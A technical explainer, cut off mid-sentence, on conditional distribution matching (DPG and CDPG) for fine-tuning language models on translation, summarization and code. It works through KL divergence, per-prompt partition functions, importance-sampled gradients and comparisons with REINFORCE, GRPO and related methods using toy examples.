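# Conditional distribution matching for prompt-dependent tasks such as summarization and translation

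## Matching a target distribution instead of maximizing a reward

Conditional distribution matching is a method for fine-tuning language models. It specifies how probable each possible output should be for every prompt, then trains a model to reproduce those probabilities. Researchers have applied it to translation, summarization and code generation, mostly where a pretrained model performs tolerably well but repeatedly breaks a particular rule. For example, a summary may name people who never appear in the article, or a Python function may fail to compile. The method grew out of a simpler one for models that generate text without a prompt, where most of the ideas are easier to see.

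A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The pretrained model, called the base model, gives x the probability a(x). Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of a copy of the base model, called the policy, which gives x the probability π(x).

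### What happens when reward is all that counts

The obvious way to adjust a language model is reinforcement learning. A reward function r(x) scores finished texts, and the training algorithm samples texts from the policy (the model being trained) and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, maximizes only the average reward. If a single text has the top score, the best policy writes that text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

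With a yes/no reward, many texts can get the highest score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that every distribution that produces only passing texts has the same maximum expected reward. A policy that keeps all the base model's variety among passing texts therefore scores the same as one that always produces a single passing sentence, and REINFORCE could in principle end up at either.

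In practice, a policy trained to maximize a reward tends to produce a narrow range of text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". Training with REINFORCE produced strings like "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". They also tried a variant whose reward was the base model's probability for a text, or zero if the text failed the classifier. All 10,000 samples from that policy were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and all of them passed the classifier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which means that fine-tuning for one thing destroys abilities the base model had, in this case the ability to write varied and coherent English.

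Much larger models have a milder form of the same problem. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on models trained to reason by reinforcement learning against an automatic answer checker. These models are right on the first try more often than their base models, but their answers vary less, so they gain less from extra tries.

### The closest distribution that meets the constraint

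Khalifa and colleagues proposed to settle first what the finished model should look like, and only then to worry about training it. Let b(x) be a constraint, a test that returns 1 if text x is acceptable and 0 if not. Plenty of distributions produce acceptable texts only. Out of these they pick the one closest to the base model, so that whatever the constraint does not touch stays as it was. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions q and a is

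KL(q‖a) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / a(x) ), summing over all texts x.

It is zero when q and a agree everywhere, and it grows when q puts a lot of probability on texts that a makes rare. For a yes/no constraint the closest distribution has a very simple form:

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, where Z = Σ a(x) b(x).

In other words, strike out every text that fails, keep the others in their old proportions, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. Take a toy base model that can write only three texts, and a constraint that the text must contain the word "amazing":

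| Text x | a(x) | b(x) | a(x)b(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was fine | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The food was amazing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| An amazing meal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Here Z = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. After filtering, the second text is still three times as likely as the third. The divergence KL(p‖a) is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A 50–50 split between the two passing texts would also satisfy the constraint, but its divergence from the base model is 1.06. The divergence is 1.20 for always writing "The food was amazing" and 2.30 for always writing "An amazing meal".

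No other choice can give a KL divergence below 0.92. If q produces only passing texts, then a(x) = Z·p(x) for every text that q can produce. Substituting this into the definition gives KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + log(1/Z). The last term is the same for every q, so the divergence is smallest when the first term is zero, which happens only when q equals p.

The unscaled product P(x) = a(x)b(x) is an energy-based model, a function that gives every text a non-negative score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, called the partition function Z, turns them into a probability distribution. For a yes/no constraint, Z is the share of the base model's outputs that satisfy the constraint, which is 40% in the toy case.

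Energy-based models can also express goals for a whole distribution of texts, which an ordinary reward cannot do because it scores one text at a time. Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, only about 7% of them of women, and set a target of 50%. They replaced the yes/no factor with an exponential one, P(x) = a(x)·exp(λφ(x)), where φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman, and they tuned λ until φ averaged 0.5 under the target distribution. Training raised the model's share to roughly 36%.

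### Training a policy toward the target

It is easy to compute the score P(x) of a finished text but harder to generate text from p, because a language model has to choose its first word before there is any text to test with b. One method is to sample from the base model and discard the texts that fail. This works, but it is slow when passing texts are rare. Training a policy to imitate p moves that computation into a single training run.

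The KL divergence is not symmetric, so it gives two ways to measure how far the policy is from the target. The forward KL, KL(p‖π), is large when the policy misses texts that the target contains. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), is large when the policy produces texts that the target makes rare or excludes. In the toy example, a collapsed policy that always writes "The food was amazing" has a reverse KL of only 0.29, but its forward KL is infinite because it never writes the third text, which the target contains. The base model has a forward KL of 0.92 and an infinite reverse KL, because it still writes a text whose target probability is zero. Dymetman notes that this second situation is the normal one. A neural language model gives every text some probability, including those the target excludes, so its reverse KL to p is always infinite and no optimizer can minimize it, while its forward KL stays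 finite.

Distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm that Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, lowers the forward KL step by step. Only one part of KL(p‖π) depends on the policy's parameters θ, and its gradient is

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(x) ∇log π(x).

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(x) makes text x more likely. Doing this for texts drawn from p is ordinary supervised training, but drawing from p is the hard part.

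Importance sampling gets around it. To estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another, weight each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. Texts that the sampling distribution produces too often then count for less, and texts it neglects count for more. With samples from the policy itself the weight is p(x)/π(x), or P(x)/(Z·π(x)), and the gradient becomes

∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z) · average over x from π of [ P(x)/π(x) · ∇log π(x) ].

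The DPG update follows: sample a text x from the policy, then set

θ ← θ + η · P(x)/π(x) · ∇log π(x),

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step.

The update no longer includes Z. Z depends only on the base model and the constraint, and neither changes during training, so 1/Z multiplies every sample at every step by the same number. In the toy case that number is 2.5, so a learning rate of 0.01 with the factor is equivalent to a learning rate of 0.025 without it. People choose the learning rate by trial, so with a single target this tuning makes up for leaving Z out.

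The update is much like REINFORCE with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward. On the first step the two are identical, because the policy still equals the base model and the weight is therefore b(x). They differ once the policy changes. Suppose its probabilities for the three texts are now 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. REINFORCE gives both passing texts a weight of 1, so the second text, which is sampled seventeen times as often as the third, gets seventeen times the reinforcement, and the gap between them widens. DPG gives the second text a weight of 0.3/0.85, about 0.35, and the third a weight of 0.1/0.05, which is 2. Multiplied by how often each text is sampled, these weights give totals of 0.3 and 0.1, the three-to-one ratio of the target. The expected update therefore moves probability back toward the third text.

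Those weights can also destabilize training, because a rare text can have a huge weight. Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting the plain version to converge, so they sampled from a frozen copy of the policy, used that copy's probability in the denominator of the weight, and updated the copy only when the policy had measurably improved. Khalifa and colleagues kept this scheme and measured improvement by the estimated forward KL. Updating the copy sped up convergence most for the rarest words.

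Another remedy, from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), is to subtract Z, the average weight under the policy, from every weight. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. When GPT-2 was trained to use the word "amazing" with batches of 256 samples, after about a million samples half of its outputs contained the word. Without the subtraction, training at that batch size never reached half. The method needs a value for Z, but Z is a single fixed number, so every sample from the whole run can be used to estimate it.

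### How it compares with reinforcement learning

KL-penalized reinforcement learning is the usual safeguard against forgetting. REINFORCE maximizes the average of r(x) alone, while the penalized version subtracts β·KL(π‖a) from that average to discourage the policy π from moving away from the base model a. Korbak and colleagues prove in the same paper that the optimal policy for this penalized objective is proportional to a(x)·exp(r(x)/β). With a yes/no reward, this policy still gives failing texts some probability for any β above zero.

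Khalifa and colleagues compared DPG with REINFORCE and a KL-penalized method on 17 constraints for GPT-2: nine single words, four word lists and four classifiers. REINFORCE satisfied the constraints fastest, but it diverged very far from GPT-2 and its outputs were highly repetitive. The KL-penalized method scored slightly higher than DPG on the constraints, but its outputs were less diverse and its training was much less stable. On the "very positive" task, two sentences made up 7,978 of the KL-penalized method's 10,000 samples. DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most diverse outputs overall.

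When DPG training stopped after 30,000 steps, the average rate at which outputs satisfied the constraints was still rising but below 100%. To test whether the algorithm was the cause, the same team tried supervised fine-tuning for the constraint that the text contain "amazing". They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and fine-tuned on most of them. At the point where the model predicted held-out examples best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word, and with further training it memorized the training texts. So DPG is probably not the main cause of the shortfall, though some 4,100 training examples is not many, and more data might have raised the 56% figure.

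Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), in *disco*, a paper on a software toolkit for these methods, later reran the DPG version with batches of 4,096. The word "amazing" appeared in 57% of samples, and the forward KL from the target was 1.47 nats. Smaller batches gave acceptable pass rates but enormous divergence from the target, which is a good reason not to judge such a model by its pass rate alone. An extra filtering step at generation time, which kept about a tenth of the samples, raised the pass rate to 100% and reduced the divergence to 0.08 nats.

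### Where the prompt comes in

All of these models generate text without a prompt. Translation, summarization and dialogue need an output that depends on a prompt, and in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) name these as the tasks DPG could not handle.

Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on KL penalties, give two reasons to care about the whole distribution even when a reader wants only one translation of a sentence. First, the spread of a model's probabilities measures its uncertainty, which matters where mistakes have serious consequences. Second, the single most probable translation is often poor, so methods that compare many candidates before choosing one do better. Khalifa and colleagues do grant that aiming for a single good output makes sense in translation.

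Distribution matching in a prompt-dependent task requires a separate target for each prompt, and each target has its own normalizing constant Z. The base model may satisfy the constraint often for one source sentence and almost never for the next, so a single learning rate cannot compensate for Z across all prompts.

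## A separate target distribution for every prompt

In their paper on controlling conditional models, Korbak and colleagues handle prompts by building the unprompted target again for each one. Let c be the prompt, which could be an English sentence to translate, an article to summarize or the first line of a Python function. The base model gives output x the probability a(x|c), and the constraint b(x,c) now depends on the prompt as well as the output. For each c they define

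P_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x,c)

Z_c = Σ P_c(x), summing over all outputs x

p_c(x) = P_c(x) / Z_c.

A conditional energy-based model maps each prompt c to a scoring function P_c. This single formula defines a potentially infinite collection of target distributions, one for each possible prompt.

The constraint has to depend on the prompt c because the same output can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. In the translation task, number words in the English source must become digits in the French, so a translation containing "2" passes if the source has "two" and fails if it has "three". In the summarization task, a summary must name at least four entities, such as people, places or organizations, and all of them must appear in the article. Neither test uses a human-written reference, so defining the target distributions takes only the base model's probabilities and a program that checks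 finished outputs.

### What the partition function measures

Take the number-word constraint and two short prompts. The table uses invented probabilities and allows three translations of each.

| Prompt c | Output x | a(x\|c) | b(x,c) | p_c(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sisters left | Les deux sœurs sont parties | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| | Les 2 sœurs sont parties | 0.06 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées | 0.04 | 1 | 0.4 |
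| See page two | Voir page deux | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| | Voir page 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.75 |
| | Voir la page 2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 |

For the sentence about the sisters, Z_c = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. For the page reference, which French usually writes with a digit anyway, Z_c = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. As in the unprompted case, Z_c is the base model's pass rate, but here it is for a single prompt. Sampling from the base model until a translation passes would take ten tries on average for the first sentence and fewer than two for the second.

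Scores P_c(x) for different prompts can be compared only after dividing each by its prompt's Z_c. "Voir la page 2" has a higher score than "Les 2 sœurs sont parties" (0.15 versus 0.06) but a lower target probability (0.25 versus 0.6), because Z_c is larger for its prompt (0.6 versus 0.1).

Z_c also measures how far the constraint moves the model. Going from a to p_c multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/Z_c. The log ratio that the KL divergence averages is therefore log(1/Z_c) for every output the target can produce, and so is the average:

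KL(p_c‖a(·|c)) = −log Z_c.

This gives 2.30 nats for the sisters and 0.51 for the page reference. Each halving of the pass rate adds 0.69 nats. In the code-generation task, about 40% of the base model's functions compiled. If every prompt had that pass rate, the divergence would be 0.92 nats for each. If pass rates vary around an average of 40%, the average divergence is larger, because lowering a pass rate raises the divergence more than an equal increase reduces it. Pass rates vary more in some tasks than in others. Korbak and colleagues found that the ratio of the standard deviation of Z_c to its mean was higher for summarization than for either of their two code constraints.

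The earlier argument for models without prompts also applies to each prompt c separately. Among models whose outputs always pass, p_c alone has the smallest possible divergence from the original model, which is −log Z_c. The distribution for each prompt can be chosen independently, so the whole collection of targets also has the lowest average divergence, whatever the mix of prompts. The mix matters once a single policy has to imitate all the targets.

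Users decide which prompts a model receives, so the target shouldn't alter how often each prompt occurs. Dividing by a separate Z_c for each prompt keeps those frequencies fixed. Filtering prompt and output together as one long text, as in the unprompted case, would change them. If the two prompts were equally common, the page reference would supply 0.60 out of every 0.70 passing pairs, or 86%, and the filtered distribution would contain far fewer sentences about sisters than before.

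### Graded rewards and the yes/no limit

Some qualities come in degrees. For a reward r(x,c) that can take any value, the corresponding target is

p_{c,β}(x) = a(x|c) exp( r(x,c)/β ) / Z_c(β),

where Z_c(β) is again whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. A large β leaves the target close to the base model, and a small one concentrates it on the outputs with the highest reward.

KL-penalized reinforcement learning, whose optimal policy has this same form, pursues the target implicitly. Writing out the reverse KL for one prompt shows why:

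KL(π‖p_{c,β}) = log Z_c(β) − (1/β) · average over x from π of [ r(x,c) − β log( π(x|c)/a(x|c) ) ].

The average on the right is the penalized reward. Since log Z_c(β) does not depend on the policy, raising the penalized reward lowers the divergence. The constant differs between prompts, but it is an added term, so it vanishes from the gradient and training this way does not require computing it.

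Now let the reward be the yes/no constraint itself. In an appendix to *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the graded target then tends to p_c as β falls to zero. The exponential multiplies the probability of each passing output by e^(1/β) and leaves failing outputs alone. Rescaling everything by e^(−1/β) changes nothing after normalization, and it puts the passing outputs back at a(x|c) while shrinking the failing ones to e^(−1/β)·a(x|c). The passing outputs now add up to Z_c, and the failing ones to

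ε = e^(−1/β) (1 − Z_c).

The graded target therefore fails with probability ε/(Z_c + ε). This probability equals the target's total variation distance from p_c, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. As β falls toward zero, e^(−1/β) goes to zero, and so does the distance, provided Z_c is above zero.

How quickly that happens depends on the prompt. For the two in the example, the graded target's failure rates are:

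| β | The two sisters left (Z_c = 0.10) | See page two (Z_c = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.003% |

A single β thus sets a much looser standard on prompts that are hard for the base model. The yes/no target has a failure rate of zero on both easy and hard prompts.

The limit does not hold at β = 0, where the penalty disappears, leaving plain REINFORCE with no single best policy. Kruszewski and colleagues add that the reward term already dominates the gradient when β is small, so training can lose diversity even though the target distribution is diverse.

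### Where the definition runs out

If no output can pass, Z_c is zero and the target distribution can't be normalized. Neural language models give some probability to every text, so this happens only when the constraint is impossible to satisfy for that prompt. Such constraints are easy to write by accident. The summarization test requires four named entities from the article, so an article that names only three has no acceptable summary and therefore no target distribution. A length limit can cause the same problem, for instance if the shortest proof of a theorem exceeds the limit. The graded target is still defined in these cases, and it equals the base model when every output has a reward of zero.

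A very small Z_c causes a similar practical problem. If the base model proves a theorem once in ten million attempts, the target is well defined, but a realistic number of samples will almost never include a proof to learn from. For their theorem-proving experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues used 10,000 problems that earlier researchers had filtered for solvability.

The target can also only reweight outputs that the base model already produces. If one correct proof is a million times rarer than another under a(x|c), it is still a million times rarer under p_c. Kruszewski and colleagues extend this point to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers in general, since its target is also a filtered base model, and conclude that such training amplifies existing behaviors and does not create fundamentally new capabilities. As a check, they had several trained models write 16 proofs each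 of one theorem, and the base model assigned high probability to all of them, though a single theorem is weak evidence. The mathematical point is also weaker than it sounds, because the base model's outputs include some with a probability of one in ten million, and the target can multiply that probability by up to ten million. The target can therefore solve a problem every time when the base model almost never does, which is a large difference in practice.

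Finally, p_c satisfies the test as written, even if its designer intended something else. One of the English sentences that Korbak and colleagues translated begins "A particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate". The checker is a lookup table that pairs number words with digits, so it treats this "one" as a number and rejects every translation without a "1". The target distribution for that sentence therefore contains only translations with an unnecessary digit.

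The base-model factor protects against some loopholes. The same checker would accept a French sentence followed by a string of all nine digits, but the base model almost never writes that, so such outputs get a tiny share of the target as long as more natural translations also pass.

### Constraints on averages

Sometimes each output is acceptable on its own, but the outputs appear in the wrong proportions. For models without prompts, Khalifa and colleagues proved that the exponential target described earlier, a(x)·exp(λφ(x)), is the distribution closest to the base model that has the required average of φ(x), or can approximate that distribution arbitrarily closely. The graded target has the same form, with λ = 1/β. For example, at β = 1 the graded target for the sisters passes 23% of the time, and it is the closest to the base model of all distributions with that pass rate.

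When a model takes prompts, the requirement that "half the outputs should mention women" can apply to each prompt separately or to the average over all prompts. If it applies to each prompt, each prompt needs its own λ_c. If it applies to the average, the closest solution has a single λ, which multiplies the odds of mentioning a woman by the same factor e^λ for every prompt.

The two readings can give different models. Suppose a base model writes about a woman in 80% of its biographies of nurses and 20% of its biographies of mechanics, and that users ask for both equally often. The average already meets a 50% target, so λ is zero and the model doesn't change. The per-prompt version requires a λ_c of −1.39 for nurses and +1.39 for mechanics, and it moves the model by 0.22 nats on each prompt. Anyone worried about stereotypes presumably wants the per-prompt version.

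Korbak and colleagues left constraints on averages to future work. A year later, the disco toolkit of Kruszewski and colleagues implemented the version that averages across prompts, with one set of λ values for all of them. They tried it on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, using a list of icebreaker questions as prompts. A classifier scored each answer on four personality traits from the Myers–Briggs scheme, and the goal was an average of 0.8 on each. The results fell well short:

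| Trait | Before | After | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Observant | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Feeling | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| Prospecting | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

Poor estimates of λ or a policy that never got close to its target could explain this. High-scoring answers are also not always good. When asked for the best advice it had ever received, the tuned chatbot replied, "Human beings do not belong to a single continent", which scored 0.86 for extraversion.

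More recent work sets a separate target for each prompt, mostly to address gender bias. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes models on template sentences about professions. Its loss is the KL divergence between the model's split of gendered words for each profession and a desired split. Unlike an exponential target, this specifies only the proportions of gendered words, not the rest of the output.

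*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on four language models, with either an even split or real employment statistics as the target for each occupation. Asking for the right proportions in the prompt generally did not help. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did very badly. For one occupation, women made up 8% of the answers before fine-tuning and 0% after DPO. According to the paper, DPO fails when the goal is a mixture because it pushes a model toward one best answer.

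*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) is closer to the exponential form. For each prompt, it works with the average values of a vector of features, and its derivation reweights a model's distribution by an exponential of those features.

### Two precursors in translation

Translation researchers trained models toward a separate distribution for each source sentence before anyone applied the idea to pretrained language models. One line of work began with posterior regularization, which Ganchev and colleagues proposed in 2010. Their method bounds the averages of chosen features and penalizes a model for its KL divergence from the nearest distribution that satisfies those bounds.

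Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*, adapted this to neural translation and ran into the problem of setting one bound for many prompts. A useful feature called the coverage penalty marks down translations that skip source words, but its value varies so much from sentence to sentence that no single bound suited them all. A loose bound often made training unstable. They replaced the bounds with an explicit target,

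Q(x|c) ∝ exp( γ·φ(x,c) ),

where φ is a list of features and γ a list of weights. Some features record whether the translation uses entries from a bilingual dictionary or phrase table. Another compares lengths. For a Chinese sentence of 10 words it gives an English translation of 12 words a score of 1, one of 6 words a score of 0.5, and one of 100 words a score of 0.12.

This looks like the graded target without a(x|c), so the right dictionary words in a random order can score as well as a proper sentence. Training on Q alone therefore cannot make a model fluent, and the objective includes a second term, the ordinary likelihood of human reference translations. The weights γ are hard to set by hand, so the method learns them together with the translation model, and the target changes during training. Zhang and colleagues say that Q would ideally stay fixed. A conditional energy-based model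 does stay fixed, and it needs no references because its fluency comes from the pretrained model.

The moving target still worked well on Chinese–English translation, where the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 29.11 to 32.51. The best version with bounds reached 30.60. About half a point of the improvement came from reusing the features at translation time to choose among candidates.

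The other precursor puts the reference translation inside the target. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, start from the fact that ordinary supervised training treats every output other than the reference as equally wrong. They spread the probability around the reference x* instead:

q(x|x*) ∝ exp( r(x,x*)/τ ).

Here r is minus the number of edits needed to turn x into x*, and τ controls the spread. At τ = 0 the target puts all its probability on the reference, which gives standard training. Each reference has its own normalizing constant. Norouzi and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output minimizes the reverse KL to this target, while their method minimizes the forward KL.

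This is the graded target with a base model that gives every string the same probability. If the reference is "the cat sat down", then "the cat sat there" and "the cat sat banana" are equally likely because both are one substitution away. A pretrained a(x|c) would give "the cat sat there" a higher probability. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) calls the target heuristically designed and proposes a replacement with better theoretical properties.

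Even so, training on damaged sentences helped. The best setting for English–French translation was τ = 0.85, which raised the average BLEU score from 36.50 to 36.91. In speech recognition, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at τ = 0.9, even though almost every training target at that setting contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 sounds.

A target distribution built from edit distance is easy to sample from. One can draw the number of edits with the right probability, make that many random changes to the reference, and train on the result as ordinary data. No such procedure exists for p_c, so training toward it relies on importance sampling.

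## Training one model on all the targets at once

Korbak and colleagues extended DPG to prompts with conditional distributional policy gradient (CDPG), which trains a single policy on all the targets. Fitting a separate model to each prompt would be of little use, since users will send prompts that weren't in the training data. A shared model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Researchers call this amortization because one training run replaces a separate sampling problem for every prompt.

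### The loss and its gradient

For a single prompt c, CDPG measures the mismatch between target and policy by the cross-entropy,

CE(p_c, π(·|c)) = −Σ p_c(x) log π(x|c), summing over all outputs x.

This is the forward KL, KL(p_c‖π), plus the entropy of p_c. Training cannot change the entropy of a fixed target, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The loss is the average over prompts:

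L(θ) = average over c from τ of CE(p_c, π(·|c)).

Here τ is the distribution of prompts. In the experiments it was uniform over 5,000 English sentences, 5,000 news articles or 5,000 Python function signatures. Each prompt has the same weight in the loss, regardless of how often the base model satisfies that prompt's constraint.

The gradient takes four lines:

∇L = average over c of ∇CE(p_c, π(·|c))

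= −average over c, and over x from p_c, of ∇log π(x|c)

= −average over c, and over x from π(·|c), of [ p_c(x)/π(x|c) · ∇log π(x|c) ]

= −average over c, and over x from π(·|c), of [ P_c(x)/(Z_c·π(x|c)) · ∇log π(x|c) ].

The first line moves the derivative inside the average, because the frequency of each prompt does not depend on θ. The second differentiates the cross-entropy and requires samples from p_c, which take a lot of compute to draw. The third therefore uses importance sampling, which draws samples from the policy instead and weights each one by p_c(x)/π(x|c). The last line writes p_c(x) as P_c(x)/Z_c. The result is the DPG gradient averaged over prompts, except that 1/Z_c varies with the prompt and no longer factors out.

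### One round of training

Each round of CDPG has six steps:

1. Draw N prompts from τ.
2. Sample M outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every output. A frozen copy of the base model supplies a(x|c) and the checker supplies b(x,c). Their product is P_c(x), which is then divided by π(x|c).
4. Average the M ratios P_c(x)/π(x|c) for each prompt. The result, Ẑ_c, is an estimate of Z_c.
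5. Put all N × M outputs into one buffer, each with its prompt and its Ẑ_c, and shuffle them.
6. Go through the buffer, updating the parameters for each output:

θ ← θ + η · P_c(x)/((Ẑ_c + ε)·π(x|c)) · ∇log π(x|c).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If all M outputs for a prompt fail, every score is zero and that prompt has no effect on the round.

The outputs in step 2 have to be sampled token by token from the policy's unmodified probabilities. Beam search, which looks for a single high-probability output, would make the weights wrong because it produces outputs at frequencies other than π(x|c). Korbak and colleagues used beam search only to generate translations and summaries for evaluation.

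Each round used N = 32 prompts, with M = 32 outputs per prompt for translation and summarization and M = 64 for code, for a total of 1,024 or 2,048 outputs. A run lasted 1,000 rounds and took about five days on two V100 GPUs. Each of the 5,000 prompts came up about six times on average, so the translation model learned from only about 200 sampled translations of any given sentence, and anything it learned about digits had to come mostly from other sentences.

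Dividing by Ẑ_c in step 6 puts all prompts on the same scale. The M ratios for a prompt are divided by their average, so the weights average 1 (ignoring ε), provided at least one output passes. For example, Z_c is 0.10 for the sentence about the sisters and 0.60 for the page reference. Suppose M is 10 and the policy still equals the base model. In a typical round, one translation of the sentence about the sisters passes and gets a weight of 10. Six translations of the page reference pass and get a weight of 1.67 each, so both prompts have a total weight of 10.

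### What happens without the division

As a comparison, Korbak and colleagues also trained a version that replaces Z_c with a single constant Z, a running average over all prompts and outputs. Since P_c(x) = Z_c·p_c(x), every weight in this version is Z_c/Z times what it should be. That factor is the same for all outputs of a prompt, and it does not depend on the policy. The training rule therefore lowers a different loss:

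L_const(θ) = (1/Z) · average over c of [ Z_c · CE(p_c, π(·|c)) ].

The page reference now counts six times as much as the sisters. If Z is 0.35, the average of the two, the multipliers are 1.71 and 0.29. This has the same effect as keeping the original loss and making page references 86% of the prompts, which is the same skew that filtering prompt and output together produces.

A different learning rate cannot undo this. If the gradients for two prompts have equal lengths, and one points east and the other north, equal weights produce a step northeast. Weights of 0.10 for the east gradient and 0.60 for the north one produce a step only about 9 degrees from north, and a larger learning rate lengthens that step without turning it. *SERA* (2026), a paper on how to divide samples among prompts in reinforcement learning, also notes that unequal scaling can change the direction of the combined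 update because the gradients of different prompts may point in different directions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same imbalance. On the first step, while the policy still equals the base model, the constant-Z update is REINFORCE with a rescaled learning rate. Let V be the policy's current pass rate on a prompt. As *RL2ML* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning follows ∇V, while maximum likelihood follows ∇log V, which is ∇V divided by V. Dividing by V puts more weight on hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models with an approximation to ∇log V and reports that this extra weight leads to very different training dynamics.

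GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm popular for reasoning models, falls between REINFORCE and maximum likelihood. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that it effectively divides ∇V by the square root of V(1 − V). On the first step, the page reference would count about 3.7 times as much as the sisters under GRPO, six times as much under REINFORCE, and the same under maximum likelihood.

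CDPG and maximum likelihood also make the same first update, because V equals Z_c at that point. Their later updates differ because V changes as the policy improves, and because maximum likelihood raises the pass rate regardless of which passing outputs become more likely. Z_c depends only on the base model and the constraint, so it stays fixed during training, and a run with a constant Z keeps its six-to-one imbalance to the end.

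### In what sense the gradient is biased

Korbak and colleagues say that a constant Z gives "biased gradient estimates". An estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity being estimated, and they are right by that definition, because the average update no longer points along the gradient of L. It points instead along the gradient of L_const, which is also a valid loss. The question is how much worse a model is when trained to minimize L_const instead of L.

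If the model could fit every target exactly, both losses would have the same optimum. Each cross-entropy is smallest when π(·|c) equals p_c, and multiplying it by a positive number does not change where the minimum is. Davis and Recht make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where a sufficiently flexible model ends up always passing, however the objective rescales the pass rates. They add that the rescaling may still affect how training gets there.

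Real models do not fit every target exactly, if only because they always leave some probability on failing outputs. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) also prove that there are filtered targets that no language model can fit exactly if it computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

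When a model has to compromise between prompts, the weights decide who pays. Consider a very crude policy that only ever writes the passing translations from the earlier table. It can prefer the shorter wording or the longer one, but it has to use the same probability for both prompts. The target probability of the shorter wording is 0.60 for the sisters and 0.75 for the page reference. The best compromise is the weighted average of the two:

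| Loss | Probability of shorter wording | Forward KL, sisters | Forward KL, page reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (L) | 0.675 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Weights of 0.10 and 0.60 (L_const) | 0.729 | 0.039 | 0.001 |

With a constant Z, the model ends up about three times as far from its target on the hard prompt, and further training will not bring it closer.

Limited training time can also lead to a poor fit, even if the model is flexible enough to fit both targets. Suppose the two prompts used entirely separate parameters, and each prompt's error shrank exponentially at a rate proportional to its weight. By the time the error on the page-reference prompt had fallen by 95%, the error on the sisters prompt would have fallen by only 39%.

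That calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but Korbak and colleagues used Adam. This optimizer scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which largely cancels any constant factor in them. If each prompt had its own parameters, Adam would remove most of the imbalance. It cannot do so when both prompts affect the same parameter, because it scales only their combined gradient. The harm from a constant Z in their experiments therefore probably came mostly from prompts sharing parameters. The harm was smallest for code, where Z_c varied least.

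Equal weighting is still a choice, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. They expect the best scaling to depend on the task. Their view is reasonable if the goal is simply to pass more often. If the goal is to match each target as closely as possible, averaged over the prompts users send, L expresses that goal directly, unlike L_const. However, dividing by Z_c makes the updates noisy when Z_c is very small and poorly estimated.

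### How the weights restore the base model's proportions

For a yes/no constraint, the weight on an output is

P_c(x)/(Z_c·π(x|c)) = b(x,c)/Z_c · a(x|c)/π(x|c).

The first factor is zero for failing outputs and the same for all passing ones. The second restores the base model's proportions among the passing outputs, as in DPG.

Suppose that partway through training the policy writes a passing translation of the sisters' sentence half the time, but nearly always the same one:

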